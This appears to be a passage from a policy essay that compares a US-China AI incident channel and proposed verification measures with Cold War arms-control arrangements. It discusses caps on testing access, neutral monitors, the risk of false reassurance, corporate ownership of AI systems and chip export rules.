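AI tests could work similarly, within the technical limits of today's verification tools. In the distillation case, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. A foreign tester limited to 3,000 questions would get less than 0.02% as many exchanges. A cap on questions would therefore protect a model fairly well against being copied this way, though a few well-chosen answers might still reveal something useful.

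Limited access works best when inspectors have a narrow yes-or-no question to answer, such as whether a missile is of a banned type or whether a hall contains more than 100,000 chips. Whether a model is dangerous is much harder to reduce to a single measurement. Governments would do better to start with chips and other hardware, where inspectors need to see less.

Politics at home also affects how much access a government will allow. In a later book, Vaynman argues that arms control becomes possible when a change of leader or social unrest makes a rival less predictable. States that had expected deception then take a calculated risk on intensive verification, as the West arguably did with Gorbachev, while those that had relied on informal understandings hedge by putting them in writing and adding light monitoring. The present arrangement between Washington and Beijing looks like an informal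 understanding. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If Vaynman is right, both governments may want to put firmer terms in writing when either man leaves office.

### No neutral countries in the room

The neutral countries could mediate at Stockholm because they were equal members of the CSCE and had a seat by right. Other Europeans helped too. Kosaka credits France and its partners in the European Communities with keeping the idea of the conference alive, and European governments with persuading both superpowers to send their foreign ministers to its opening. The AI channel has only two members, so anyone else needs an invitation to take part.

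There may be good reasons to start with only two governments. Kosaka notes that détente in the 1960s proceeded mainly between pairs of governments, largely because a wider conference would have meant treating East Germany as a state, which West Germany refused to do. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, poses a similar difficulty today. A broad agreement on computing power would benefit from its cooperation, but Beijing would not negotiate with it as an equal party.

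Coe and Vaynman point out that an outside monitor could in principle avoid the problem of secrecy, which neither rival can do alone, by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to believe that the monitor would report cheating honestly and that the other side could not infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. The second condition is especially hard to meet for AI, because a spy would only need to copy a file. The monitor would be safer if it never held any model weights, and only ran agreed tests or kept hashes of data that a company would have to produce on request.

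Switzerland is the most obvious host, since both governments accepted Geneva as the venue for their 2024 talks. It would also be a natural place for the neutral data centre that Harack suggests, if they ever build it. But accepting a venue is weak evidence that they want a mediator.

Singapore has working relations with both the United States and China, and in 2025 it brought researchers from both countries together to draft a list of shared priorities for safety research. In November, both governments gained a reason to doubt it. On November 15, the State Department announced that Singapore, the United Kingdom and seven other countries had joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including from theft and smuggling. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese spokeswoman said Beijing opposed closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners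 sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The next day, Washington named Singapore among the countries through which chips might leak to China.

The same declaration weakens any British claim to be neutral, although Britain's AI Security Institute probably has more experience of testing frontier models than any other government body outside the United States. None of the nine partners belongs to the European Union. The EU's strength is in drafting, since it already has a compute threshold and a scale of deadlines for reporting incidents, the two things missing from the September texts. Its AI Office should also receive reports from any company, American or Chinese, that sells the most capable models in Europe. Beijing may still see the EU as biased because most of its members belong to NATO.

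The United Nations has the widest membership and, since 2025, its own scientific panel on AI. It could collect evidence and give smaller countries a voice, including those that suffer an incident, as Australia did. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so it is unlikely to consent to a UN role in the channel. China's position that AI should benefit all humanity fits the UN better, but that position falls well short of a request for the UN to handle Chinese incident reports.

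So far Washington and Beijing seem to prefer dealing with each other directly. According to VOA, people briefed on the preparations for Shenzhen told Reuters that communication had relied largely on contact between senior officials. A broker's best option may be to do work that needs no invitation, such as writing definitions of an incident that the two governments could later adopt without admitting where they came from.

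### Notices that reassure too much

Even a misleading notice does no harm to a government that gives it the right weight. A partial measure is worse than none if it leads a government to drop a precaution that the measure does not replace, or if it gives a rival more than the government gets in return.

Take the first case. Suppose that a government sees a 10% chance that its rival is hiding a dangerous project, which would cost it 50 if nobody were watching. Watching costs 3 and prevents the loss. Since 10% of 50 is 5, it should watch. The rival then declares that it has no such project. An honest rival always says so, and a dishonest one gets the same statement past the checks with probability *f*. The chance of a hidden project is now

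0.1*f* / (0.1*f* + 0.9)

With weak checks, say *f* = 0.9, the chance falls only to about 9%, and the expected loss is still 4.5. A government that then stops watching because it has an agreement is worse off than it was without one. It can safely stop only if the checks catch at least about 43% of false declarations (*f* below about 0.57). These figures are illustrative, but governments should keep their own intelligence on a rival's AI until they know how good the checks are. The CSCE states kept watching with their satellites, which the Stockholm Document did not restrict.

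The incident channel carries a similar danger because officials may take silence to mean that nothing has gone wrong. An American agency that finds an unexplained intruder might assume that Beijing would have called if a Chinese AI agent were loose. But the September texts do not oblige Beijing to call, and VOA reported that the channel was not yet operational in mid-November. Until both sides have tested it, officials should not treat silence as evidence either way.

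Sceptics of arms control also warn that governments grow attached to a negotiation and stop accusing the other side of cheating, for fear of ending the talks. The US government has shown little sign of this over AI. It published the distillation charges 17 days before the September announcement and the chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

Beijing has a reason to use talks to gain time. According to The Business Times, the trade truce had rested on a tacit bargain in which Washington held back new technology restrictions while China supplied critical minerals. After the rule, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" to prevent further controls. An incident channel gives China little extra time because it does not require the United States to pause anything. An unverifiable joint limit on training would be far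 riskier, because a side that kept the limit would fall behind a rival that broke it and kept sending reassuring notices.

### Systems that governments do not own

Once Gorbachev had decided to allow inspections, the Soviet General Staff had to accept them. The head of an American AI company is not under the president's command and can challenge a presidential order in court. A government may therefore promise a rival information that it has no power to collect from its own companies.

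Stockholm's rule that the host gives notice, whoever owns the troops, partly addresses this problem. An AI agreement could similarly make each government answerable for the companies based in its country, and let it use domestic law to get the information from them. This would also address the problem of a government blaming a company for something the government itself approved or tolerated. The American agencies' phrase about "Chinese government awareness" suggests that Washington would not believe such a denial anyway. Beijing might be just as suspicious if OpenAI's agents turned up in a Chinese network.

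The chip rule shows how widely a government can apply its law when it wants to. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second counts as 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 such chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

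A foreign data centre also needs American permission if it later starts to offer a Chinese company that much computing power, even for chips it installed long before. The Commerce Department expects sellers to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and to treat a refusal to share this information as a red flag.

A government that can demand all this of a data centre in Malaysia could demand notice of a very large training run in Texas. It could make notice a condition of a licence to train above a certain size, and require reports of serious incidents within days. The obstacle is political. After the summit, Trump told Fox News he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. A duty to report would cost companies very little of that. It would also cost them far less than the pause in advanced AI development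 that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, demanded in November.

The objection about ownership mostly doesn't apply to military AI, because armed forces command the systems they use, even when companies built them. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. His department could tell China about the command's exercises in advance without any company's permission.
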